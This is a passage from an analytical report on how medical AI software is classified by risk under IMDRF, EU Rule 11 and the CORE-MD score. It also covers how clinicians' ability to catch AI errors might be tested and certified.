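Software informs clinical management if its output will not trigger an immediate or near-term action, for instance because it only lists treatment options. It drives clinical management if clinicians use the output to guide the next test or treatment, as when it sorts patients by urgency or picks up early signs of disease. It treats or diagnoses if someone will act on the output immediately or soon.

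For a critical condition, a product that only informs clinicians is placed two categories below one that diagnoses. This placement assumes that clinicians who are only given information will consider other evidence before they act. The manufacturer declares the product's purpose, and the categories do not require proof that clinicians use the output this way.

Whether a product informs or drives care can depend on a few words in its description. An FDA summary reposted by Innolitics describes eCARTv5, which uses hospital records to estimate a patient's risk of deterioration and displays it as a score from 0 to 100. According to the summary, the display "drives providers to follow standardized clinical workflows" for patients at elevated risk. Another manufacturer could describe a similar score as information about risk and leave the workflow to the hospital. If the condition is critical,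 that description would lower the product from category III to category II, although nurses might respond to both scores in the same way.

The 2014 categories do not mention autonomy as such. IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025) lists varying degrees of autonomy as a source of risk specific to software, and recommends describing how outputs fit into the clinical workflow. It supplements the older categories without replacing them, and it is not guidance on classification. The older approach also remains influential. In 2017, IMDRF recommended that the need for independent review of a product's clinical evidence depend on the software's function and the patient's condition. By September 2025, eight jurisdictions, including the United States, the EU and China, had implemented that guidance, and five others had partly implemented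 it (IMDRF, 2025).

### The EU's Rule 11

Rule 11 of the Medical Device Regulation sets the risk class of most medical software in the EU. Software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is normally in class IIa. It is in class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and in class III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration. Software that monitors vital signs has its own thresholds, and all other software is in class I.

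A device's class affects how much outside review it gets. Manufacturers certify class I devices themselves, while higher classes require a notified body, which examines more of the documentation as the class rises. Class III devices generally also need a clinical investigation (a study in patients).

Rule 11 is worded on the assumption that somebody will use the software's information to make a decision, but the class does not depend on how carefully they make it. A tool that helps physicians recognise strokes stays in the same class even if a neurologist checks every scan. However, the EU's guidance on the rule refers to the IMDRF categories, so the distinction between informing and driving can still affect the class.

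The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would write this distinction into Rule 11. The same proposal contained the unsuccessful plan to take medical devices out of most of the AI Act. Amand-Eeckhout (2026), of the European Parliament's research service, reports that an evaluation blamed the current device rules for unnecessary costs, bottlenecks and delays in patients' access to devices. According to RAPS, a Commission official told a conference that the new Rule 11 should better match software classes to clinical risk.

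Under the proposal, software would be in class I unless one of these conditions applied:

- Class III: the software is for a critical situation with a risk of causing death or irreversible deterioration.
- Class IIb: it is for a serious situation with a risk of causing serious deterioration or surgery, or it drives management in a critical situation.
- Class IIa: it is for a non-serious situation, drives management in a serious one, or informs management in a serious or critical one.

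Lawyers disagree about the effect. Simmons & Simmons' *EU proposes overhaul of MDR & IVDR* describes class I as the default for software that does not inform or drive management in serious or critical situations. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* concludes that almost all medical software would still be in class IIa or higher. The second reading fits the text better because, as COCIR's *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* (2026) points out, class IIa expressly includes non-serious situations, and the highest applicable class prevails. It is therefore hard to see what would remain in class I.

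The same overlap creates uncertainty about the highest risk class. Software that informs physicians about a critical condition fits the description of class IIa but may also fit that of class III. Whether informing lowers the class at all might depend on later guidance.

The Parliament's public health committee has largely kept the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The full Parliament is due to vote in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

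The boundary of class I also matters for assessing human control, because software that moved down to class I would no longer need assessment by a notified body and so would no longer be subject to the AI Act's oversight duties in Articles 14 and 26.

### The CORE-MD score

Risk classes indicate who must check a product but give little guidance on which studies it needs. CORE-MD, an EU-funded project of clinicians, engineers, lawyers and regulators, developed a score to guide that choice. *CORE-MD clinical risk score for regulatory evaluation of artificial intelligence-based medical device* (Rademakers, Biasin and colleagues, 2025) describes the score as follows.

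| Item | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical association and oversight | Strong association, easy oversight, full transparency | Moderate association, difficult oversight, incomplete transparency | Weak association, no possible oversight, no transparency |
| Technical validation | Broad external | Narrow external | Internal only |
| Clinical performance: condition | Non-serious | Serious | Critical |
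| Clinical performance: function | Informs | Drives | Diagnoses or treats |

The first item concerns how well the output corresponds to the patient's condition and whether a person can check it. The second depends on how much the test data differ from the training data. Internal validation uses data from the same institution, equipment and kind of patient. Broad external validation uses separate data from other centres, equipment, observers and patient groups, while narrow validation varies only some of these. The last two items add up to a clinical performance score between 2 and 6. The total ranges from 4 to 12, and a higher total means more risk.

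Rademakers and colleagues advise extended evaluation before approval if the clinical performance score is 5 or more, or if clinical performance and technical validation together reach 6. These subtotals prevent a good result on one item from hiding a dangerous use. The total score also affects how much evidence is needed. For the 2023 version of the score, *Expert advice on criteria for the regulatory evaluation of ML and AI* (Rademakers, Biasin and colleagues, 2023) recommended limited evidence before release for totals of 4 to 7 and extended evidence for totals of 8 to 12.

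If a product scores low, its manufacturer could obtain a certificate after a pilot study, on condition that it collects more evidence once the product is in use. A high-scoring product would first need a full comparison with existing care, and the riskiest products would probably need a randomised trial. According to the 2023 report, both groups need early evidence of clinical usefulness and safety, but only manufacturers of high-scoring products must study usability and users' training needs before release.

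That division is questionable for products that depend on clinicians to catch errors. A low-scoring product could enter hospitals before anyone has tested how well its users recognise a wrong output. EU device law separately requires manufacturers to reduce the risk of use errors, but a clear screen and well-placed buttons are not evidence that a nurse will notice a false alarm.

### Scoring an alert

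Suppose a hospital alert warns that a patient may be developing septic shock. The condition is critical (3 points) and the alert only informs (1 point), so its clinical performance score is 4. If the manufacturer has validated the software broadly at other hospitals, technical validation adds 1, and the sum is 5. The alert can still start with limited evidence if the total is not too high.

If the manufacturer tested the alert at only one similar hospital, validation is narrow and adds 2 to the score. The total is then 6, so the alert needs extended evaluation. The manufacturer could avoid extended evaluation by validating the software more widely.

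Suppose the alert guides treatment, for instance because the instructions tell staff to use it to decide whom to treat first. Its function then changes from informing to driving, and clinical performance rises to 5. This alone makes extended evaluation necessary, however broad the technical validation is.

The oversight item can also change the result, but only when the other items already bring the total close to the cut-off. With broad validation and an informing role, the alert has 5 points before this item. Easy oversight brings the total to 6, difficult oversight to 7 and impossible oversight to 8. If the cut-off of 8 from the 2023 report applies, only impossible oversight triggers extended evaluation.

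In the score as a whole, too, the difference between easy and difficult oversight never changes the amount of evidence required before approval. Condition, function and validation can combine in 27 ways. In 17 of them, the product needs extended evaluation however easily people can check it. In 4, it never needs extended evaluation, and in the remaining 6, it does only if oversight is impossible.

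The score also does not show when software starts acting without approval. The blood pressure product's drug suggestions (A1) and automatic renewals (A3) both concern treatment of the same condition, so they receive the same points for clinical performance. An assessor might rate the renewals as difficult to oversee instead of easy, but that would not change the evidence required.

Hardian Health, a consultancy, objects in its *CORE–MD* that assessors may disagree about whether oversight is easy or difficult. That disagreement would not matter for the decision before approval, but disagreement about whether oversight is difficult or impossible, or about whether the alert informs or drives, could matter a great deal. The oversight item also combines three properties, and the published table has no grade for software that has a strong clinical association but whose outputs nobody can check.

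Hardian Health also notes that the score does not cover large language models, which can perform many functions and give variable answers. A chatbot that summarises a record and then recommends surgery would need more than one score.

The score is based on expert judgement. Thirty-three clinical experts voted in the first round and 26 in the second, and 80% supported using a score to guide evidence requirements. They did not agree to adapt the requirements for companies with certified quality systems. The score has no official status, and it is not yet known whether products with low scores cause less harm. Rademakers and colleagues call for the score to be scientifically evaluated.

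### Whether a planned review should count

The CORE-MD score is lower if people can check the output, but not if the manufacturer merely plans for them to do so. Software that outlines an organ on a scan may use a neural network that nobody can interpret, but if it draws the outline over the original image, a clinician can see whether the outline follows the edge of the organ. Rademakers and colleagues would give this tool 1 point for oversight. A program that groups patients by patterns in their data, with no known correct grouping to compare with, gets 3 points, even if the instructions require a physician to approve every result.

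Their main reason is that the value of a planned review depends on the reviewer, whose expertise and experience the manufacturer does not know. Less experienced clinicians may benefit most from a tool but be least able to oversee it. Rademakers and colleagues also see no rigorous, repeatable method for ensuring that explanations help users recognise bad advice, or for preventing automation bias. Real-time oversight may even reduce safety where the software is faster and more accurate than people. Planning for a clinician to be present should also not relieve the manufacturer of all responsibility.

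The experiments on wrong advice in the previous section support these reasons. However, Rademakers and colleagues do not apply the principle entirely consistently. In explaining the clinical performance score, they write that a diagnostic tool that is critical in one setting could be non-serious in another "with extensive human oversight". An assessor who followed this remark would credit oversight under a different item. Their advice to score the most critical possible use limits the problem, but a revised version should state whether oversight may lower the condition score.

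COCIR, the trade association of Europe's medical imaging, radiotherapy and health IT industries, wants Rule 11 itself to count clinicians' oversight in favour of a lower risk class. Its members would benefit from this, but the argument should still be taken seriously. Software usually harms patients through what somebody does with the output. If a qualified person can stop a wrong output before it reaches the patient, the probability of harm falls, and a classification based on risk ought to reflect that. A rule that ignored this review would treat software that advises a cardiologist like software that advises a patient alone at home.

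COCIR also considers oversight easier to verify than the difference between informing and driving. An assessor can ask whether a professional sees the output before anyone acts, whether they can reject or reverse it, and who monitors the product over time. COCIR would count only oversight that is "real and effective, not merely nominal or retrospective".

| Situation | Without a professional's oversight | With a professional's oversight |
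|---|---|---|
| Critical | Class III | Class IIa |
| Serious | Class IIb | Class IIa |
| Non-serious | Class I | Class I |

As a safeguard, the proposal never lets oversight lower a product below class IIa, so a notified body would still examine the product and the manufacturer would still have to comply with Article 14. Class I would be for products used in non-serious situations, with or without a clinician.

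COCIR would put a program in a lower risk class if professionals oversee it, but its definition of oversight is too broad to justify this. It includes professionals "on the loop", such as a physician who monitors performance on a dashboard without confirming each output. That physician may notice in March that a program has been recommending too much insulin since January, which is too late to protect a patient who took the wrong dose in January.

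COCIR's main objection to "inform" and "drive" is that manufacturers could word the intended purpose to obtain a lower class. The same objection applies to its own draft rule, under which the class depends on whether the output is "intended to be used with healthcare professional oversight". A manufacturer could move a product for detecting melanoma from class III to class IIa by adding a sentence about professional review to the instructions. The word "effective" prevents this only if somebody tests effectiveness, and the draft rule does not specify a test.

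COCIR gives software that predicts sepsis for health care professionals as an example of class IIa. But routine use did not reveal the poor performance of the sepsis model in the previous section, so reviewing individual alerts is a weak substitute for proof that the model performs well.

### Giving credit for errors that reviewers catch

A compromise would start from the CORE-MD position and give credit only after the manufacturer has shown that reviewers improve the result. Rademakers and colleagues allow for this, since they would adapt the score if reliable methods for evaluating explanations became available.

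The size of the credit could follow from three measurements. Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false override rate. The share of results that are still wrong after review is:

remaining errors = *e* × (1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*) × *f*

The errors that remain after human review are those that reviewers miss and those they introduce. Suppose the software is wrong in 10% of cases, and reviewers catch 60% of its errors and wrongly change 2% of its correct outputs. The remaining error rate is 4% + 1.8% = 5.8%. Review has reduced the error rate by more than two fifths, which could justify accepting somewhat less evidence about the software alone.

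If a better version of the software is wrong in only 2% of cases and the reviewers perform as before, about 2.8% of results are wrong after review. The review now adds more errors than it removes, so it deserves no credit on this measure. With these reviewers, this happens whenever the software's error rate is below about 3.2%. A manufacturer would therefore have to show the benefit of review again after a major improvement to the software. The formula also counts all errors equally, so an assessor would need to weight them by severity if the reviewers prevent fatal overdoses and introduce only harmless delays.

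Credit of this kind should apply only to the type of user who took part in the study. A study showing that cardiologists catch most of a program's errors does not justify accepting less evidence for a version sold to general practitioners.

A manufacturer could earn the credit in stages. MobiHealthNews' *FDA floats new draft guidance, created by international group, on software* quotes an IMDRF draft under which software first sold to inform clinicians about a serious condition could collect data to support a later claim that it diagnoses the condition or drives care. Evidence about human review could be collected the same way. Hospitals could first use the septic shock alert to inform staff, and its manufacturer could measure how often they recognise false alarms and missed cases before asking regulators to let the alert guide treatment.

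A weakness of this approach is that clinicians may check an alert more carefully while it is only one source of information than they will once a protocol depends on it. Evidence from the first stage would then overstate their detection rate in the second, so the manufacturer would have to measure it again under the new protocol.

The middle course also requires more work than adding a sentence to the instructions. The extra work is justified if the manufacturer wants to replace part of a clinical trial with a claim about human behaviour. A manufacturer that does not want to study its reviewers could still gain approval by proving that the software is safe without them.

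### Products approved without a clinician's reading

The makers of some diagnostic products have taken that route. In April 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness. It was the first autonomous AI diagnostic system the agency had authorised in any field of medicine. No eye specialist has to interpret the photographs. Patients who test positive go to a specialist, and those who test negative return for screening after 12 months.

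In their pivotal trial, published in 2018, Michael Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites in the United States. Clinic staff without experience in retinal photography took the pictures after brief training. An independent reading centre established the correct diagnosis from more extensive images.

The software detected 87.2% of patients with more than mild retinopathy, against a target of 85%, and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it, against a target of 82.5%. The researchers had agreed on these targets with the FDA beforehand. The software could give a result for 96.1% of participants.

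The trial tested the arrangement that clinics would use, including the people taking the photographs. Because no clinician would change the software's result, patients' results would be as accurate as the software. COCIR argues that clinical investigations are often poorly suited to diagnostic software and that retrospective data may be stronger. Stored photographs could have provided a larger sample of retinas, but they would not have shown whether ordinary clinic staff could take usable pictures.

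The remaining risk lies in false negatives, which about one in eight patients with the disease received in the trial. A specialist can correct a false positive, but nobody reviews a false negative until the next screening. The safety of these patients therefore depends on the accuracy of the software and on whether they return for that screening.

In 2025, DERM, skin cancer detection software made by the British company Skin Analytics, reached the EU market on similar terms. It assesses magnified images of skin lesions and received class III certification for use without a clinician's reading. That May, England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service on new treatments and technologies, recommended using DERM for three years while the service collects more evidence. NICE identified several gaps in the evidence, including DERM's accuracy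 in people with black or brown skin. The main danger is again a false negative, because a patient whose melanoma the software judges benign may never see a dermatologist.

Both products would need extended evaluation under the CORE-MD score. Both diagnose, and sight-threatening retinopathy is at least a serious condition while skin cancer can be a critical one, so each product scores at least 5 for clinical performance. Having a clinician read every image would not lower this score, although it would lower the products' class under COCIR's rule.

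A product that assists a clinician needs evidence about the clinician and the software together. If IDx-DR only advised an ophthalmologist, for example, the 2018 trial would not be enough, because the trial did not measure how often ophthalmologists correct the software or wrongly overrule it. A manufacturer that removes the clinician no longer has to provide this evidence, but has to show that the software is accurate enough for patients whose results nobody will check.

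## Testing whether a clinician can exercise control

A manufacturer that relies on clinicians to catch its software's errors has to test the clinicians and the software together. Device makers already use usability engineering, also called human factors engineering, to test whether people can operate their products safely. Its methods are a good starting point, but they are better at finding confusing screens than at measuring how often clinicians reject a wrong diagnosis.

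### What usability engineering already requires

The main international standard is IEC 62366-1, *Application of usability engineering to medical devices* (IEC, 2015; amended 2020). It requires manufacturers to describe the intended users and setting, identify the mistakes users might make, and select dangerous scenarios for a final test, called the "summative evaluation". Manufacturers improve the design through repeated trials before this test, which must provide objective evidence that people can use the interface safely.

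The standard defines a use error as a user's action or inaction that leads to a result other than the one the manufacturer intended or the user expected. A radiologist who signs a wrong AI report without noticing the mistake could fit this definition. However, the standard does not count a device malfunction as a use error, and it excludes device failures from its dangerous scenarios unless a use error caused them. A manufacturer could therefore argue that a wrong AI output is a device failure, and leave out the scenarios in which a clinician has to catch one. This argument is weak for software with a known error rate. A program that misses one haemorrhage in twenty, the rate expected from its validation study, is working as specified, and its users will encounter these misses in normal use.

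The 2007 edition did not apply to clinical decision-making related to a device's use, according to the consultancy Userfocus. The scope of the 2015 edition contains no such exclusion.

In the United States, the corresponding guidance is the FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2026). Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the August revision, the first since 2016, updated the terminology and left the core expectations unchanged. In the 2016 text, the FDA recommends testing the final design under realistic conditions with at least 15 people from each distinct group of users. Participants perform every critical task, meaning any in which a mistake could cause serious harm. The manufacturer's employees should not normally take part.

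The FDA describes this test as mainly qualitative. It should show which part of an interface causes mistakes, so that the manufacturer can fix it, but it does not have to measure how often those mistakes occur. Fifteen people are usually enough to find the problems. In a study the FDA cites, groups of 15 users found on average 97% of the known problems in a piece of software. But 15 people are too few to estimate precisely how often clinicians catch wrong AI outputs. If each of 15 clinicians saw one wrong output and nine rejected it, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 80%.

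The IEC and the FDA both rank design changes first among remedies for use errors, followed by protective features such as alerts, and then by warnings and training. After a failed test, the FDA does not accept a promise of more training without data showing that the training works. In clinical AI, a reminder about automation bias is easy to add, but it is a warning and so ranks last. If radiologists miss the software's errors on blurred scans, the manufacturer should first consider making the software reject those scans.

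Manufacturers do not always have to send the FDA their test results. The agency's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions* (2026) sets out when they should. For a device with critical tasks, this depends on the interface's history of use, its complexity and the adequacy of existing risk controls, as Lenz explains in *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information* (2026). The FDA's examples of complexity include programming, monitoring and long sequences of steps. Deciding whether to accept an AI tool's flag can be the hardest part of the job, but a tool with one flag and one "accept" button might seem simple by these examples. Lenz advises manufacturers to be ready to share their results anyway, because FDA reviewers tend to expect them.

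The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, has one appendix on validating performance and another on evaluating usability. Henry and Forton (2026) discuss the draft's recommendations under the heading "Human-AI Team". A test of human control has to connect performance and usability, because the error detection rate depends on both which errors the software makes and who sees them.

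### Checklists and empirical tests

The EU AI Act requires systems that people can effectively oversee. Langer and colleagues expect the methods for auditing this to fall somewhere between a simple checklist and a full experiment.

A checklist with items such as training and a stop button is quick to use and gives hospitals a clear target. But it is hard to say when the list is complete, because an auditor could also ask which skills a reviewer needs or how long anyone should review outputs without a break. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) contains a more detailed catalogue. For its "autonomy and control" dimension, the assessor works through risks, criteria and measures before reaching an overall judgement.

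In an experiment, people oversee the system for a set period while researchers record whether they detect wrong outputs, intervene when necessary and override correctly. Researchers can also compare arrangements, such as two kinds of explanation or two work schedules. Langer and colleagues point out that such studies are expensive and require expertise in psychology or human-computer interaction. A result may not hold in another setting, or after a software update or a change of staff. The later *On the complexities of testing for compliance with human oversight requirements* also raises the question of when to update the tests.

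Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and adding an experiment if the result is not clear enough. But a clear result can be wrong, because a hospital can pass a checklist even if its reviewers miss most errors. It would be better to base the decision to run an experiment on how much patients' safety depends on the reviewer. If the software's errors would do serious harm unless someone caught them, the manufacturer should run the experiment regardless of the checklist result. A checklist may be enough if the errors are minor and easy to reverse.

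Both methods are hard to use when there is no agreed correct answer. Langer and colleagues give the example of fairness, which has several definitions that no system can satisfy at once. Many diagnostic questions are easier because, for example, a later scan can often show whether a patient was bleeding. But when two treatments are defensible, as with the small thyroid nodule described earlier, experts must agree which outputs would be unacceptable before anyone can count errors.

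### Deciding who should catch which errors

Before an experiment begins, somebody must define what the reviewer is responsible for. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) offer a framework for this, developed at a seminar of researchers from computer science, psychology, law and other fields. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. At a minimum, a person must be able to take over when the software fails or reaches its limits. A stricter standard requires the person to detect wrong outputs and decide whether to override them. The strictest requires the person to reject wrong outputs and accept right ones well enough that person and software together outperform either alone.

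One example is software that looks for bleeding and signs of stroke on CT scans of the head. It flags suspicious scans, moves them up the radiologist's worklist, marks the suspicious area and drafts wording for the report. The radiologist decides what the final report contains. The software may perform poorly on scans that are blurred by movement, taken after surgery, or show calcium deposits that it misreads. If it misses a haemorrhage, the absence of a flag may falsely reassure the radiologist.

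The framework divides oversight among three groups. Radiologists check individual scans as they read them. Senior radiologists and safety staff look for patterns across many patients, such as clusters of overrides or a sudden change in the number of alerts. Regulators and compliance officers check whether the hospital uses the software only as approved.

People who review one case at a time may not notice that software performs badly on average, as with the sepsis model described earlier. Aggregated figures can show this, but they may hide a serious error among many harmless ones. A test of radiologists should therefore include only errors that someone could recognise in a single case, and the hospital needs another way to find the rest.

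Gaube and colleagues also list preconditions for success, which overlap with the conditions for effective oversight described earlier. They add that overseers must notice the relevant information, interpret it correctly and be willing to act on it. These can help explain a poor test result. For example, if radiologists miss errors on blurred scans because the screen hides a warning about image quality, teaching them about automation bias will not help much.

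The researchers turned the framework into a template and applied it to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and radiology. Filling it in exposed some problems, such as unclear responsibility between two overseers in the hiring example. But they filled in the templates themselves, and they did not measure whether radiologists catch more errors when working under the resulting plan. The framework is useful for planning a test, but a completed template is not evidence that oversight works.

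### Running the test

A test of the head CT software could use stored scans, so that no patient's treatment depends on the outcome. The manufacturer first lists the errors that radiologists must catch. These might include a haemorrhage the software missed, a calcium deposit it flagged as blood, and a scan that has no flag because it never reached the software. The list should give each error's severity and define what counts as catching it, including how quickly, since correcting the report two hours later may be too late for a patient with a haemorrhage. The best errors to plant are those the software made in earlier studies, since invented ones may be easier to spot. Independent experts establish the correct reading of every scan, using the patient's later scans where possible.

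Participants should be typical of the people who will use the software. For the head CT software, these may include trainees who read scans at night and emergency physicians who act on the flags. Under the FDA's criteria, specialists and emergency physicians would probably be distinct groups because their expertise affects how they use the device. Each group would then need its own result. Participants should receive the same training as future users. The test should take place some time after the training, because people forget what they have learned. The FDA considers an hour's break acceptable in some cases and a gap of one or more days appropriate in others.

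The researchers then plant errors at about the rate users will encounter in practice. If the software is wrong in 5% of cases, a session of 100 scans would contain about five errors, in unpredictable places. Participants can consent to a study of the software without learning how many errors there are. The session should be long enough for them to get used to the software being right.

The working conditions should also be realistic. The FDA recommends reproducing distractions, multiple alarms and multitasking where these could affect how people use a device. Radiologists would use their normal viewing software and work through a queue of scans, with the usual time for each and calls from the emergency department. Researchers should not remind them to check the AI's output or ask them to think aloud, because people do not work that way in practice.

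The researchers compare the software alone, the radiologists alone, and the radiologists with the software. They can calculate the software's result from its stored outputs. Each radiologist reads half the scans with the software and half without, and the researchers swap the halves between participants so that the scans read with the software are as difficult overall as those read without it. Only the comparison with the software alone shows whether the radiologists' review improves on its output. Several of the trials described earlier lacked one of these comparisons.

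Finally, the test should check whether radiologists can act on their doubts. In one scenario, a radiologist disagrees with a drafted report and has to change it, move the scan up the queue and alert the stroke team. Researchers record how many participants succeed, how long they take and how many give up. To test whether staff can stop the software, they can simulate a faulty update that makes it flag every scan. In the example by Gaube and colleagues, a radiologist can override an individual output, but the clinical lead suspends the software. The test should therefore show whether a radiologist can reach the clinical lead at three in the morning, and what happens to the scans already in the queue.

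Interviews after the test can reveal why participants did not intervene. The FDA recommends asking neutral questions about every use error and about "close calls", in which the user recovered in time. A radiologist might explain that senior colleagues dislike changes to AI reports, a reason the researchers could not have learned from watching the screen.

### When review removes more errors than it adds

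The test provides the numbers for the formula introduced in the previous section, where *e* is the AI's error rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false override rate:

remaining errors = *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Without review, the share of wrong results would be *e*. Review helps only if the remaining errors are fewer than that, which simplifies to:

*de* > *f*(1 − *e*)

The left side represents the errors that reviewers remove, and the right side represents the errors they introduce. Suppose radiologists review 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong. With a false override rate of 2%, they introduce 19 errors among the 950 correct outputs. The table shows how the total number of errors depends on their detection rate.

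| Detection rate | AI errors missed | Errors introduced | Errors remaining | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 19 | 39 | 50 |
| 38% | 31 | 19 | 50 | 50 |
| 30% | 35 | 19 | 54 | 50 |

If an AI tool is wrong in 5% of cases (*e*) and radiologists wrongly change 2% of its correct results (*f*), they must catch *f*(1 − *e*)/*e* = 0.02 × 0.95 / 0.05 = 38% of its errors to break even. If they catch only 30%, more results are wrong after their review than before it.

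The formula assumes that reviewers who notice an error also correct it. Suppose radiologists notice 60% of the errors but correct only half of those, because overriding the AI takes too long or they replace one wrong diagnosis with another. The effective detection rate is 30%, and their review does more harm than good. An assessor who asks participants only whether they noticed anything wrong would miss their failure to correct the errors.

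The formula also gives all errors the same weight. Suppose five of the 50 errors are missed haemorrhages that could kill the patient, while the other 45 would lead only to an unnecessary second look. Reviewers who catch 30 errors have a detection rate of 60% whether or not those 30 include the haemorrhages. If a missed haemorrhage counts as much as 20 minor errors, the software alone has a harm score of 145. If the reviewers introduce only minor errors, catching 30 reduces the score to 39 when those 30 include all five haemorrhages, but only to 134 when they include none. The weight of 20 is a judgement, which the assessor should make before seeing the results.

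### How many errors to plant

A small test measures the detection rate imprecisely. If reviewers catch 60 of 100 planted errors, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about 4.9 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or nearly 10 points, in each direction, so the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 50% to 70%. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 370 planted errors.

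At an error rate of 5%, a test with 100 planted errors requires 2,000 readings. If 20 radiologists each read 100 scans with the software, at five minutes per scan, the readings would take about 167 hours in total. Readings without the software would add to that time.

The 1,900 correct outputs would be enough to estimate a false override rate of 2% to within about 0.6 percentage points. Combining the two margins gives a best estimate that review prevents 11 errors per 1,000 cases, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3 to 19. A test of this size could establish that review helps, but how much it helps would remain very uncertain.

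Even these margins are too narrow, because the calculation treats every reading as independent. A hurried radiologist may miss all five errors in a session, and every radiologist may miss the same subtle haemorrhage. Adding radiologists and a greater variety of errors therefore improves the test more than having the same few radiologists read more scans.

### How a test can mislead

People who know that a test contains errors look harder for them. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person gathers evidence until they have enough to justify intervening. A suspicious reviewer requires less evidence, and so catches more errors but also rejects more correct outputs. A radiologist might normally catch 60% of errors and wrongly override 2% of correct outputs. If suspicion raised the false override rate to 5%, the standard statistical model of such tasks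 predicts that the detection rate would rise to about 75%. In the example of 1,000 cases, the final results would then contain roughly 60 errors, compared with 39 before and 50 for the AI alone. If a manufacturer reported only the detection rate, this would look like an improvement.

If a test contains far more errors than occur in practice, review looks more valuable than it is, even if reviewers behave the same way. If 500 of 1,000 outputs were wrong, reviewers with a detection rate of 60% and a false override rate of 2% would reduce the errors from 500 to 210. At the realistic rate of 50 errors per 1,000 outputs, they would reduce them only from 50 to 39. An assessor can correct for this by using the real error rate in the formula, but changes in behaviour are harder to correct for. Gaube and colleagues note that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring, so detection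 may well fall when errors are rare.

Expert participants can also make a product look safer than it is. Suppose specialists in brain imaging catch 80% of errors and trainees catch 30%, both with a false override rate of 2%. If the test includes equal numbers of each, the average is 55%, well above the break-even rate of 38%. But when trainees work alone at night, their review would make the results worse, because they catch fewer errors than the break-even rate requires. The FDA warns that problems are harder to find when users are highly skilled, and that participants in clinical studies generally receive different training and closer supervision than ordinary users. Even a large trial may therefore overstate how well clinicians will oversee the software in practice.

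The FDA lets manufacturers classify a use error as a "test artifact" if interviews show that unrealistic test conditions caused it. For example, a radiologist might have missed a haemorrhage because the test did not provide the patient's earlier scans. Manufacturers may be tempted to explain away bad results this way. If they classify many errors as artifacts, the FDA says the manufacturer may have to repeat the test under more realistic conditions.

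Rare, severe failures are the hardest to test for. If one output in 200 contains a dangerous error, 2,000 readings would include only ten. The researchers can add a separate session with 30 dangerous errors among a smaller number of ordinary scans. But even if the radiologists caught all 30, their true miss rate could still be as high as about 10%, and they would probably be more alert than usual because errors were so frequent. Such a session can provide stronger grounds for rejecting a product than for approving it. If radiologists miss a third of the dangerous errors when one appears every few scans, they are unlikely to do better on a night shift when one appears every few weeks.

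## Certifying products, developers, hospitals and users

A usability test measures how well one group of clinicians caught the errors of one version of a program. Hospitals, patients and courts rarely read such studies and tend to rely on certificates. A certificate of human control could attest that a product lets clinicians reject its outputs, that the manufacturer has a sound way of testing whether they can, that a hospital gives someone the time and authority to do so, or that a particular person exercises this control well. No existing certificate appears to cover all of these.

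Each type of certificate also has a different natural issuer. Notified bodies and the FDA have expertise in products, accreditation bodies visit hospitals, and hospitals and professional boards judge people. A new body may have to share the job with an older one. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, for example, cannot relax the rules for a medical AI product unless the agency that regulates the sector takes part, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. None of these issuers has an agreed threshold to apply. According to *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance*, current frameworks do not clearly define how oversight should increase with autonomy, or what level of review remains meaningful. An issuer must therefore set its own threshold or certify only that a procedure exists.

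### Products

To check a medical device against Article 14 of the AI Act, a notified body will work mainly from the manufacturer's technical documentation, which must include an assessment of the oversight measures the product needs, including those that help users interpret its output. The instructions for use must describe these measures to the hospital. For the head CT software described earlier, the notified body could check whether the manufacturer treated missed haemorrhages as a risk, whether the screen warns about blurred scans, and whether radiologists in the usability test were able to correct a drafted report. It can demand further tests and, if it is not satisfied with the manufacturer's, run its own.

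The notified body does not inspect the hospitals that will use the software, so it can certify that radiologists are able to oversee the software under the conditions the manufacturer describes, but not that a given hospital provides those conditions.

Technical standards could make the assessment more predictable. If a manufacturer follows a harmonised standard that the European Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that the product meets the corresponding legal requirement. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting a standard, prEN 18229-1, on logging, transparency and human oversight. Because it is meant for AI in every sector, it is unlikely to set clinical thresholds, such as how many haemorrhages a radiologist has to detect.

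The international specification ISO/IEC TS 8200, published in 2024, defines controllability by whether an operator can observe an AI system's state, change that state and take over control. This criterion suits a surgical robot better than diagnostic software, because a radiologist can switch off the head CT software at any time but will not do so if its wrong answer looks convincing.

Certification catalogues provide more detailed requirements. Under the catalogue by Poretschkin and colleagues, the assessor first analyses how much protection the application needs. The "autonomy and control" dimension then covers how tasks are divided between people and software, and whether users have the information and means to exercise control. The catalogue groups possible measures by whether they concern the data, the AI component, the surrounding system or its operation. An assessor of the CT software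 would therefore have to examine the radiologist's worklist as well as the neural network.

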